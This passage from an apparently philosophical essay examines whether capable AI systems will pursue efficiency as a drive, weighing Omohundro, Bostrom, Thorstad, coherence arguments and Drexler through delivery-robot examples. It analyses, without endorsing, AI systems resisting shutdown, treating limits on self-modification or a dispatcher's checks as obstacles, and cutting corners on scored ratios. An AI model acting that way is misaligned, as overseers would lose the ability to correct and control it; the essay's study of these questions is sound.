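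Omohundro's argument is about systems that act in the world and are powerful enough to change their own software, which limits its conclusion. He supports the premise about goals with a separate argument that agents with circular preferences waste resources and have a reason to repair themselves. He told his audience at the 2008 conference that his reasoning covered all the systems discussed there, once they became sufficiently powerful. Much of this prediction depends on what "sufficiently powerful" means, since a chess program can become extremely good at chess without acquiring a model of itself.

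Where the premises do hold, the agent pursues efficiency as a means to its other goals. A commenter under *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's argument, makes this point about the drive to be rational. Someone had objected that people will give up some of their rationality for pleasure, which looks like evidence against such a drive. The commenter replied that this is like doubting that people earn money in order to spend it because they keep spending it on holidays in Tahiti. Similarly, the evidence against an efficiency drive would be an agent that burns fuel for nothing when it could easily stop, not one that burns a lot of fuel to get what it wants.

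An agent that valued saving for its own sake would not fit Omohundro's scheme well. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists, as an exception to the drives, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Such an AI would have no reason to acquire anything, and it might do best by switching itself off. It would produce nothing, so it wouldn't be efficient. Omohundro calls agents with the opposite goal, using up their resources, "perverse" and sets them aside as irrelevant to practical technology.

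### From "would help" to "will be pursued"

Bostrom reached similar conclusions without using the word "drive". His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things would make an agent more likely to reach its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One of these things is better technology, which at its simplest means more efficient ways of turning given inputs into valued outputs. For example, a software agent might want faster algorithms, and an agent that builds things might want to use less material and energy.

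Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the instrumental convergence thesis into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help agents with many different goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, but Thorstad argues that the inference needs more support, because agents usually have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest to advance one. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his own aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

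Thorstad writes about power, but his distinction also applies to efficiency. Suppose a robot delivers meals in a care home and would finish each round 20 minutes sooner if it stopped chatting to the residents. The saved time would help it deliver the next meal on time, but it may carry on chatting if it also values the residents' company, or their having company.

The best reply starts from Bostrom's observation that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons and act on them. To this one can add that efficiency is an easier case than power. Robbing a bank conflicts with other things that Thorstad values, but rewriting a search routine so that it runs faster may conflict with nothing. If a saving leaves everything else the agent cares about untouched, having several goals gives it no reason to refuse. Thorstad doesn't deny that people pursue useful things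 in moderation, and says himself that he very much hopes to be paid every month. For harmless savings, then, the step from "would help" to "will be pursued" seems fairly safe, as long as the agent really does choose actions for the sake of goals. (Thorstad mentions doubts about whether AI systems are like this, but leaves them aside.)

The argument is less safe for the extreme version, in which autonomous systems try to make every joule and every atom count. Thorstad notes that arguments about catastrophe need a claim about how far agents will pursue power, not just that they will pursue it, and the extreme version needs a similar claim about efficiency. Bostrom's appeal to intelligence doesn't support that claim, because a more intelligent agent is also better at seeing when a saving isn't worth having. Bostrom himself makes this point about rationality. An agent with inconsistent beliefs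 could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it never expects to meet one, it may reasonably save itself the effort of making its beliefs consistent. He also gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Even if speed is useful to an agent, the agent may not accept the fastest method available. Thorstad discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours, because that is the quickest way to run its trials. When Thorstad put the plan to GPT-4o, an older language model, its reply rejected the plan on moral grounds. A model's replies in conversation are weak evidence of what it would do if it had the means. But only a system that puts speed above everything else would favour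 the plan, and the usefulness of speed doesn't show that anyone will build such a system.

A mathematical argument also supports convergence. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) modelled an agent that moves between states, each with a reward. They proved that for at least half of the possible ways of swapping the rewards among the states, the agent does best to move somewhere that keeps more options open. The model suits efficiency rather well, because a delivery robot that reaches the village with charge to spare can go everywhere it could have gone without it, and to some further places too.

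Thorstad objects that we learn little from a count of swaps about an agent that has only one set of values. In his example, the agent values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most ways of rearranging those numbers would make it prefer to keep running, but they don't affect its actual preference, which is to shut down. To predict an agent's behaviour from the count, we'd need to know how designers and training pick goals, and nobody has shown that they pick them as if by shuffling. A robot that wants only to deliver today's parcels and then stop may have no use for the spare charge, even if many hypothetical robots with other goals would.

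### Efficient by definition

Another argument for an efficiency drive starts from what intelligence is. Roman Yampolskiy's *Efficiency Theory* (2011) proposes efficiency, understood as improvement over brute force (trying every possibility in turn), as a common basis for theories of information, computation and intelligence. On this view, intelligence is roughly the ability to find methods that improve on brute force. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how hard the new tasks were.

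Neither definition of intelligence as efficiency implies that a highly intelligent AI would care about being efficient, because being able to find quick methods is different from wanting to use them. Inferring that it would care repeats the mistake about the mail sorter, this time starting from a definition instead of from competition. Consider a combination lock with three digits, which has 1,000 settings. A program that can detect each digit clicking into place needs at most 30 tries, so it does much better than brute force and has some intelligence in Yampolskiy's sense. But if its owner leaves it running overnight with nothing else to do, it has no particular reason to prefer 30 tries to 1,000.

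Chollet's definition also measures efficiency in the use of particular inputs, namely prior knowledge and experience, and energy isn't one of them. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at a new game. One needs 10 rounds of practice and 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and the other needs 1,000 rounds and 1 kilowatt-hour. The first system is a hundred times as efficient in its use of experience, and correspondingly more intelligent by Chollet's definition, even though it uses ten times as much electricity. Even if intelligence in this sense did come with a motive, it would be a motive to learn from little practice, not to save energy.

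Someone could define intelligence so that a system counts as intelligent only if it tries to save resources. This definition would not help us predict what advanced AI will do, because we would still have to find out whether the capable systems that companies build try to save resources.

### Efficient at what?

Recent work on power raises a further problem for claims about a universal drive. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses decision theory to formalise the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea but concludes that it may be of limited use for prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing a good deal about its final goals. The idea is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

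Tarsney's result is about power, so applying it to efficiency is an inference, but efficiency seems to have the same problem. Suppose that an agent can get the same answer from three programs:

| Program | Seconds | Joules |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 9 |

Program C is slower than A and B and uses more energy, so we can predict that any agent that wants the answer and has some use for time or energy will avoid it, whatever its other goals. If a second and a joule each count as 1 point, A uses 10 points and B uses 9, so B is more efficient. If a second counts as 2 points, A uses 12 and B uses 13, so A is more efficient. The value of a second depends on what the agent wants to do with it, so we can't predict its choice between A and B without knowing its goals. Ranking the programs is easier when one resource is far scarcer than all the others, which may be a rough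 counterpart of Tarsney's exception for very powerful agents.

The same difficulty arises when efficiency is measured by output. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use its remaining resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each test adds less certainty than the last, but the agent keeps testing if it has no better use for its resources. Its efficiency in paperclips per joule falls towards zero, yet it wastes nothing by its own standard, because every test makes success slightly more probable. An observer who expected a universal efficiency drive to make the agent produce paperclips frugally would therefore mispredict its behaviour.

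Bostrom makes a similar point about people. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient by the usual economic measure, but the handloom weavers who opposed them may have had good instrumental reasons. They wanted to earn a living from their skill, and the looms were a poor means to that end.

The strongest evidence for a measure of efficiency that doesn't depend on goals comes from intermediate products. *Instrumental convergence* argues that superintelligences would all want to transport matter and energy efficiently, whether they wanted paperclips, diamonds, a single button kept pressed or a galaxy full of happy beings. That is plausible, because any of them could use the energy that would otherwise be lost in a cable. But a cable that loses less energy might take more material and time to build. The agent that wants the button kept pressed may need power within the hour and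 accept the losses, while the one that wants a galaxy full of happy beings can wait for the cable that loses less.

The resource balance principle has the same dependence, since its formula contains U. In the body with 25 units of space, the best division was 9 units for the heart and 16 for the lungs because the lungs had the larger weight. If the weights were swapped, the best division would be 16 for the heart and 9 for the lungs, and the original division would use the space poorly. A surgeon who measured both organs exactly couldn't tell which was too big without knowing what the body was for.

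## Do arguments from exploitable preferences show that agents will want to avoid waste?

Whether an agent is wasting energy depends on what it wants, but one kind of waste seems to count as waste under any goal. An agent with circular preferences can pay for a series of trades and end up with what it had at the start, minus the payments. Philosophers call such a series a money pump. Omohundro's case for self-repair starts from agents like this, and other writers on AI have used them to argue that capable systems will end up with consistent goals.

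### Thirty coins for nothing

Suppose that a trading program compares used vans on three scores (invented here) and prefers whichever van wins on at least two of them.

| Van | Speed | Range | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Van A beats B on speed and load, B beats C on speed and range, and C beats A on range and load. The program starts with van C and 30 coins, and it will pay 1 coin to swap its van for one it prefers. A dealer offers it B for C, then A for B, then C for A. It accepts all three swaps and ends up with van C again and 27 coins. After ten rounds of these swaps, it has van C and no coins.

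The rule isn't obviously foolish. A committee of three that votes by majority can have the same circular preferences if one member cares only about speed, another about range and the third about load.

The 30 coins are a waste only by the program's own preferences. Someone who enjoyed driving a different van every week might think they were well spent. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline could claim to have pumped her for money, but she wanted to spend time in Paris and come back.

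### From the pump to a utility function

A utility function can't rank options in a circle, because utilities are numbers. If u(A) is greater than u(B), and u(B) is greater than u(C), then u(A) is greater than u(C). An agent that chose vans by their utilities would never pay for a series of trades that left it with the van it started with.

Coherence arguments are meant to run in the other direction, from avoiding losses to having a utility function. Thornley (2023) sets out the usual version in *There are no coherence theorems*. The first premise is that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies, and the conclusion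 is that we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility. Writers who use this argument often add that such systems will gather resources and resist being shut down.

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that lies on the ground and twitches maximises a function that gives 1 to whatever the robot actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The trading program likewise maximises a function that gives 1 to making those thirty swaps in that order and 0 to everything else. So even if we know that a system maximises some utility function, we can't conclude that it will save anything.

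Grace accepts that an observer can always write down such a function, but points out that it may not match what is going on inside the system. In her example, two couples sit in two parked cars. The first couple are happy to sit and talk. The second are arguing because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

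Grace's Assistant-Bot is closer to the van trades. It offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. The bot is losing a dollar a week by its own standards if it wants the user to have a good membership and to keep her money, but weighs these aims differently in different comparisons. It may instead have wanted this sequence of trades, in which case it has lost nothing by those standards. Grace calls the resulting pressure a force for coherence. It changes how likely various behaviours are but rules none out.

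### An agent that repairs itself

Grace describes three ways this pressure could operate. The agent could reform its own preferences, its makers could reform them, or more coherent rivals could outcompete it. She concentrates on self-reform and expects the other two to be similar, though she says she hasn't thought them through. The three may be similar in strength, but only self-reform requires an agent that cares about its own waste.

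*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary Grace wrote for the research group AI Impacts, lists four other conditions for self-reform. First, the trading program would have to detect that its rule leads in a circle, which is hard if its preferences are scattered through its code. Second, the likely loss would have to be large enough to deserve attention. If the program has 30 coins and no income, and finding a better rule would cost 40 coins in computing time, it should leave the rule alone. Third, the program would have to treat the loss as a reason to change. It might instead conclude that losing money is good, since each swap that lost money was an improvement. Fourth, it would have to be able to alter its preferences.

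If the program meets all four conditions, it still has to choose which of its three preferences to reverse, and that choice determines whether A, B or C ends up at the top. Any of the three reversals would stop the dealer equally well, so wanting to avoid waste gives the program no reason to prefer one. Grace expects reformed agents to end up much like their old selves but less conflicted. For example, a creature that treats a red ball as worth between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting something unrelated.

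In a footnote, Grace doubts whether a truly incoherent creature should want to reform, by its own standards, though she guesses that such creatures often do. The trading program shows why one might doubt this. It wants to keep its coins, which gives it a reason to drop its preference for C over A. But that preference also gives it a reason not to reform, because a reformed program would refuse a swap that the current one would pay a coin to make.

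*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) rejects the common view that rational agents try to preserve their goals in order to achieve them, a view that would strengthen the case against reform. It argues that an agent which abandons a goal hasn't thereby failed to take a required means to any goal it has. If that is right, the program can drop its preference for C over A without any failure of means–end reasoning. But it can equally well drop its wish to keep its coins. It would then go on circling until the money ran out, and by its new standards it would have wasted nothing. So changing its own preferences leads the program to avoid waste only if it still wants to keep its coins afterwards.

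### Makers who do the repairing

An engineer who saw the program lose 30 coins could replace the two-out-of-three rule with one that adds up the scores. Vans A, B and C each have a total of 15, so the program would be indifferent between them and wouldn't pay to swap one for another. The new rule would also prevent such losses with vans that nobody has built yet, because a total can't rise with every swap and return to where it began.

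The new program chooses coherently between vans, and no dealer can drain its money through a circle of trades, but it contains nothing about waste. The engineer cared about the coins, while the program just adds three numbers and compares the results. A training process could produce the same rule without an engineer's insight if it scored programs on the van and money they ended up with, and if the practice trades included enough circular ones.

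Sometimes a system's makers have a reason to change it even though it has no reason to change itself. In another of Grace's examples, an AI values red balls more on Tuesdays. This preference is unusual but consistent, so the AI can't be exploited with a money pump. Suppose its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the AI then buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The owner and the AI together could have done better, so she has a reason to alter the AI. AI Impacts notes that makers mainly want a system's preferences to match their own, so it is unclear whether coherence gives them any further reason to change the system.

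### Competitors who never see the circle

Suppose that hundreds of firms run copies of the original trading program, each with small random changes, and that firms close when they run out of coins. One copy happens to contain an extra line that forbids swapping A for C. Starting from C, it pays 1 coin for B and 1 for A, refuses the third swap, and keeps its remaining 28 coins. Its firm survives while the others fail. This is survival without intention, as with Alchian's lucky travellers, although an observer might think that the program had worked out what the dealer was doing.

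The dealer then acquires van D, which scores 4 for speed, 4 for range and 6 for load. D beats A on range and load, and C beats D on the same two measures. The extra line forbids only a direct swap from A to C, so the dealer offers D in between. The program swaps A for D, D for C, C for B and B for A. Each cycle costs 4 coins, and after seven cycles the program has van A and no money.

Competition might then favour programs that also refuse D for A, but these would survive only until someone introduced a van E that created another circle. A stock of 20 vans contains 1,140 groups of three, any of which might form a circle. Competition removes only the circles that a dealer has found and exploited. Similarly, the bird attacked its reflection because its species had never had to cope with shiny bumpers. A self-repairing agent would look for circles before it lost anything, and might notice that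 the two-out-of-three rule caused them all.

So a loss on van D is good evidence that the program wasn't checking for its own waste, unless checking would have used more resources than it saved. Success on van D is much weaker evidence that the program was checking, because the engineer's program, which adds up the scores, succeeds just as easily without checking for anything.

Competition may also leave much incoherence in place. Grace points out that people still choose inconsistently between the gambles in the Allais paradox, after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She adds that engineered systems have sometimes done quickly what took evolution that long, so the human record may be a poor guide to how fast AI will change.

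### Avoiding waste without a utility function

The coherence argument also claims that an agent must maximise expected utility to be safe from dominated strategies. Thornley objects that no theorem says this. The best-known candidate, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, says that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

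- **Completeness.** For any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble on X to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

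The theorem isn't about losing money. Thornley finds similar gaps in the other theorems that people cite. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Much therefore depends on completeness, which can wrongly seem trivial. If an agent is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one pot will settle the choice. But an agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences, so no utility function can represent them.

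Gaps also seem to allow a money pump. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. It doesn't prefer them to the album, so it may swap. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so it may swap again and end up a dollar poorer. But it didn't have to make either swap. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, the agent would then refuse the egg without it. Thornley shows that this policy blocks every pump of this kind. The policy also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work backwards from its later choices.

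Shah replied to Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent can state how much it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and no series of moves that ends where it began has a positive total price. Then if the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it must demand payment to move from 3 back to 1. Otherwise the three moves together would be a money pump. The original trading program breaks this condition because it pays 1 coin for each move, and so 3 coins for the full circle.

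Thornley accepted the theorem but said it only rules out circles. Shah had already acknowledged that it assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. By the end of the exchange they agreed on most of the substance and mainly disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or just left out some assumptions. Thornley seems right that earlier writers should have stated the completeness assumption, since a reader unaware of it would think the conclusion much better supported than it is.

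*Why not subagents* replies instead that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete those preferences. Thornley answers that this argument considers only one decision rule, which compares each new offer with what the agent currently has and ignores what it has given up. The agent with the egg loses its dollar under that rule, but it wouldn't if it remembered the dollar.

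A commenter under *There are no coherence theorems* challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences, and he replied, "Working on it." *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that current AI agents, unlike people, can't identify choices in which neither option is better and the two aren't equal, which might suggest that incomplete preferences are rare in AI. Developers will build them in on purpose, though, if they are persuaded by *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which argues that safe systems need them. People apparently manage with incomplete preferences. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2013) describes them as ubiquitous in ordinary life and argues for revising decision theory so that it can advise people who have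 them.

An agent can avoid all of these losses without maximising expected utility or caring about losses. Thornley's policy could be a deliberate resolution, or a list of rejected options and a line of code that checks each new offer against the list.

### What has to be there already

These arguments assume that a system has preferences and that we can say what they are. In a comment under Katja Grace's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility internally. He compared utility with the health points of a video game character, who dies when they reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and people do die when they suffer too much damage, but it doesn't follow that a person has a number of health points. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that it would be a great advance to prove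 that doctors should use such a number to decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it could help with that decision, but thought it would be useless or worse for someone trying to design an artificial liver.

This is a fair criticism of Grace's examples. We understand the couple in the parked car because we already know that people want things, and we understand the trading program because we can read its rule. With a neural network, we can't assume that it wants things or simply read its rule. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further than Ngo and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a model's internal states. Even if that is too pessimistic, anyone who says a network is wasteful by its own standards needs some independent evidence of what those standards are.

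*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* suggests that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as maximising expected utility, a test that doesn't require looking inside the system. The twitching robot fails this test because a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts it just as well as one that models the whole world, and is much shorter. Shah objected that many people's best model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. The test also wouldn't show much about whether a system wants to avoid waste. The best short description of the engineer's program is that it chooses the van with the highest total. The program may well count as goal-directed about vans, but that description doesn't include an aim of saving money.

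In a comment on Grace, Shah agrees with her that coherence arguments work if we assume that an agent cares about things and that what it cares about is fairly simple. He objects to inferring from an agent's intelligence that it cares about things. Grace responded by distinguishing systems with weak goals, where outcomes sometimes affect their decisions, from systems with strong goals, which pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. She thinks that the force for coherence moves systems from weak goals towards strong ones, but probably doesn't exist for systems with no goals. Shah called the step from intelligence to weak goals "relatively weak".

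Coherence arguments can therefore supply only part of the case that an efficient system wants to avoid waste. They give an agent that already wants to keep its coins a reason to stop losing them by trading in circles. They don't explain how it came to want coins, and a program that doesn't value coins loses nothing it cares about by paying them. Even for an agent that values coins, the arguments cover only losses that come from conflicts among its preferences. A perfectly coherent agent might still run a slow search routine or heat an empty building, because it hasn't noticed the waste or the saving isn't worth the trouble.

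Grace also suggests that coherent strategies are generally less wasteful. A company that rotates three chief executives with different priorities might expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next, and it would get more done if it kept just one of them. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how efficient the company is, and it would be true even if nobody there cared about waste.

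The missing first step has to come from somewhere else. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists coherence theorems, selection and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as reasons to expect agents that behave as utility maximisers. A reward explicitly encodes an objective but, as Turner argued, the trained network need not have reward as its goal.

Current language models show how much inconsistency can survive training and commercial competition. *Utility Engineering* (2025) modelled their preferences with a single utility function. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether one ordering of the options, plus random noise, could account for models' choices. If it could, a model that picked A over B in 70% of trials and B over C in 80% should pick A over C in at least 80%. Violations of this condition were significant in every combination of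 model and dataset, and no single ordering with the usual kind of noise explained the results. Several orderings predict the choices better, which makes the models look similar to the program that judged vans on three separate scores.

Violating this condition doesn't always create a money pump. A model that picked A over C in only 60% of trials would violate it, but it would still choose A more often than C, so its preferences wouldn't form a cycle that a dealer could exploit. Models also usually lose nothing by answering such questions inconsistently, so neither they nor their makers have had much reason to remove the inconsistencies.

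## How would an AI behave under each reading?

The four delivery robots left identical logs because they only ever faced the same two roads. In new conditions they would behave differently, and we can work out how from what drives each one. The shaped robot follows a fixed rule, the cost-signal robot turns away from strain, the instrumental robot saves charge so that it can deliver parcels, and the final-valuing robot wants efficiency for its own sake. Distance was only a proxy for battery use, so from here on the final-valuing robot wants to deliver as many parcels as possible per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

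### Four tests

| Test | Shaped robot | Cost-signal robot | Instrumental robot | Final-valuing robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 4 km road opens | Stays on the 6 km road | Stays until something leads it down the new road, then switches | Switches when the road appears on its map | Switches when the road appears on its map |
| Energy becomes free and time unlimited | Stays on the 6 km road | Still avoids the road that strains it more | No longer has a reason to prefer the short road | Still takes the short road |
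| Spending 1 kWh now saves 5 kWh later | Ignores the chance | Probably avoids the extra effort | Spends the 1 kWh if it will need the savings | Depends on the period over which it counts the ratio |
| Nine parcels take 1 kWh each and one takes 6 | Delivers all ten | Depends on how strongly strain deters it | Delivers all ten if it has charge to spare | Skips the costly one |

When the 4 km road opens, the shaped robot turns left as usual and drives 50% further than it needs to. The cost-signal robot has never driven the new road, so it has no strain level to associate with it. Like some of the walkers in exoskeletons, it can adapt only after something leads it to try the alternative. The instrumental and final-valuing robots compare distances on a map, so they can switch on their first trip. But if the new road climbs a steep hill that isn't on the map, both will waste charge on it. The shaped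 robot's habit then uses the least charge, even though the shaped robot doesn't pursue efficiency and those two robots do.

When charge and time are unlimited, the instrumental robot gains nothing by saving charge, and it may prefer the long road if the surface is smoother and fewer parcels break. The final-valuing robot still tries to save energy, even when electricity is free. The cost-signal robot also carries on as before, since its motors strain just as much on free electricity.

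For the third test, suppose a garage off the route will grease the robot's wheels. The detour takes 1 kWh, and the grease saves 5 kWh on the next day's round. The shaped robot drives past because it has no rule about garages. The cost-signal robot might learn to visit the garage if driving became easier at once, but the saving comes a day later and the robot makes no forecasts. The instrumental robot would gain 4 kWh overall, so it goes if it expects to need the charge and drives past if it is being retired tonight.

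Saying that the final-valuing robot values efficiency for its own sake doesn't settle what it will do, because we also have to say over what period. The other robots don't have this problem. The robot normally delivers ten parcels a day on 10 kWh, a ratio of 1. If it visits the garage, today's ratio falls to 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91, and tomorrow's rises to 10 ÷ 5, or 2. Over both days it is 20 ÷ 16, or 1.25. A robot that wants the highest ratio today therefore refuses the grease, while one that wants the highest ratio over two days accepts it.

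In the last test, delivering all ten parcels takes 15 kWh, or 0.67 parcels per kWh. Skipping the parcel that needs 6 kWh leaves nine parcels for 9 kWh, which raises the ratio to 1, so a robot that values the ratio skips that parcel. Leaving out a parcel raises the ratio whenever that parcel takes more energy than the average of the rest. A robot that cared only about the ratio would therefore keep dropping the parcel that takes the most energy until only those that take the least remained. If nine parcels take 1 kWh each, it has no reason to deliver more than one, because delivering one gives the same ratio as delivering all nine.

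The instrumental robot aims to deliver parcels, so it uses the 6 kWh to deliver this one if it has the energy and no better use for it. If six more parcels that needed 1 kWh each were waiting at the depot, it would leave this one and deliver those instead. Someone trying to explain why a robot skipped a parcel therefore needs to know whether it had charge to spare.

A shaped robot could skip the parcel too. If training had scored it on parcels delivered per kWh, it might have ended up with a rule to ignore one remote farmer. We could tell the two robots apart by moving the farmer next door to the depot. The final-valuing robot would deliver her parcel before anyone else's, while the shaped robot would go on ignoring her.

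### What follows for AI systems

A program that runs the cooling in a data centre might waste almost no electricity through ten mild summers. If optimisation shaped it to be efficient in those conditions, it may keep using settings suited to mild weather during a heatwave. If it models temperature and electricity use and tries to save electricity, it can recalculate its settings, and will probably do well if its model is right.

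The garage test also applies to self-improvement, which uses resources now to save them later. Only a system that foresees the saving has a reason to seek self-improvement. Omohundro (2008) expected such a system to treat limits on changing itself as obstacles if it had enough to gain, and expected outside restrictions to lead to a contest of measures and countermeasures. This prediction doesn't apply to the shaped robot or the cost-signal robot, because neither has plans that the limits could obstruct.

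Shaped systems can still become more efficient every year, because people and other programs redesign them. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes AI development as separate jobs, such as designing, training and testing components. As specialised tools take over more of these jobs, the technology as a whole can improve quickly without any single system improving itself. A fall in energy use per answer from one generation of AI to the next is therefore poor evidence that any generation was trying to save energy.

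Plentiful resources should make an instrumental agent less careful with them, but only if its goal has a limit. A robot that only has to deliver today's parcels can have all the charge it needs, while one that wants as many parcels as possible delivered, anywhere and for ever, could always use more. Predictions that AI systems will avoid wasting any energy therefore fit agents with unlimited goals much better than agents with a job to finish.

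Corner-cutting can come from two mistakes. One is to reward a ratio without fixing the amount of output. A customer-service system scored on cases closed per minute does well by avoiding difficult customers, whether it values the score or just has a habit of passing them on. Fixing the output helps, since a robot that values efficiency as an end but must deliver all ten parcels can raise its ratio only by using less energy. The other mistake is to leave something out of the goal. If a robot values efficiency only as a means, and its goal is to get parcels to the right address in any condition, it may throw them over the gate to avoid driving to the door.

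Suppose a human dispatcher has to approve each route, which takes ten minutes. The shaped robot waits if its rule includes waiting, and doesn't represent the ten minutes as lost. Whether the final-valuing robot counts the wait as a loss depends on which ratio it values. Waiting barely affects parcels per kWh, but every check lowers parcels per hour, even if the check is useful.

The instrumental robot might regard the dispatcher as a help. If she knows that a bridge is closed, ten minutes with her can save an hour. Drexler generalises from such cases, arguing that human oversight is a source of value in design and planning and that asking people for advice will often be economical. This seems right when people know something the system needs for its goal. It doesn't cover a dispatcher who stops the robot from driving across gardens, if the robot's goal doesn't include protecting gardens.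 To that robot, her check takes ten minutes and makes the route longer. An instrumental agent's view of a check therefore depends largely on how much its goal includes what the checker cares about.

### Does pressure to be efficient make a system safer?

Optimising a system for one limited task removes what the task doesn't need, just as a race car is built without room for a busload of passengers. In an AI system, unneeded abilities use memory and computation, so a process that penalises the use of both will tend to exclude them. Elaborate plans with surprising side effects also become less likely, because planning uses these resources too. Writers on AI risk often treat strong optimisation as a danger, because a system that searches hard enough may find a plan nobody wanted. Drexler replies that they have in mind open-ended objectives with weak limits on resources.

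For this, Drexler requires a task bounded in space, time and scope, and an objective that penalises resource use and effects outside the task. The designer can set the penalty for computation above the actual electricity cost to keep the system narrow. This uses shaped efficiency as a safety measure, since the designer weighs resource use and side effects so that the system doesn't have to.

Drexler's main example is Google's translation system, which had no goal beyond translating the current sentence. Gathering resources for the future would have been a waste by that standard, however intelligent the system was. The garage test has a similar result if the robot has only one round to do. Greasing the wheels then uses 1 kWh and saves nothing, so pressure to save energy would remove any tendency to visit garages.

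Critics doubt that the abilities can be separated so easily. A commenter on *Bounded AI might be viable* agrees that the ideal would be an AI that reasons very well in a narrow domain but can't reason well about, say, taking over the world. But the commenter adds that, at our current level of understanding, the narrow ability seems hard to get without the general one. *AI optimization not options or optimism* objects that Drexler's approach suits AI narrow enough to look like a tool, and that the more general a system becomes, the more we have to think of it as an agent.

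Events since 2019 have favoured the critics on one point. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, yet many people now translate with general language models that can also plan a road trip. This doesn't refute his claim, which applies only to systems optimised for efficient translation. The makers of general models spread the cost of one large network over many uses, and ordinary training doesn't penalise the network for abilities that a particular user doesn't need. Drexler also argued that a system can know a great deal and still have a bounded task, as a good translator needs some history and chemistry. That may be true, but a bounded task is a weaker protection than lacking the ability to make a dangerous plan, because a system with that ability could use it if someone gave it a bad task.

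Pressure to economise can also remove things that people would want to keep. If the delivery robot has a spare brake that it never needed in testing, the brake counts only as extra weight when the robot is scored on parcels per kWh. Drexler's penalty for unintended effects would protect the brake only if the designer had thought of the accident it prevents.

### Do capable systems all want things?

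Perhaps the four robots differ only because they are simple, and anything capable enough would behave like an agent with goals. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares comes close to saying this in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This is a claim about behaviour, not about feelings or inner mechanisms. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start talking about its goals.

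Soares argues that long, difficult jobs require this kind of wanting, and that being good at such jobs is nearly the same thing as wanting. The world is too complicated for anyone to foresee everything that will go wrong during a large engineering project. A system that switched to a new target after each setback would never finish, so a system that finishes probably keeps returning to the same target.

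He also claims, with less argument, that the target needn't be the one training rewarded. He cites birth control as evidence that evolution never gave people the goal of having as many descendants as possible. An AI that has become very good at overcoming obstacles might likewise pursue something its makers never intended, and treat their attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

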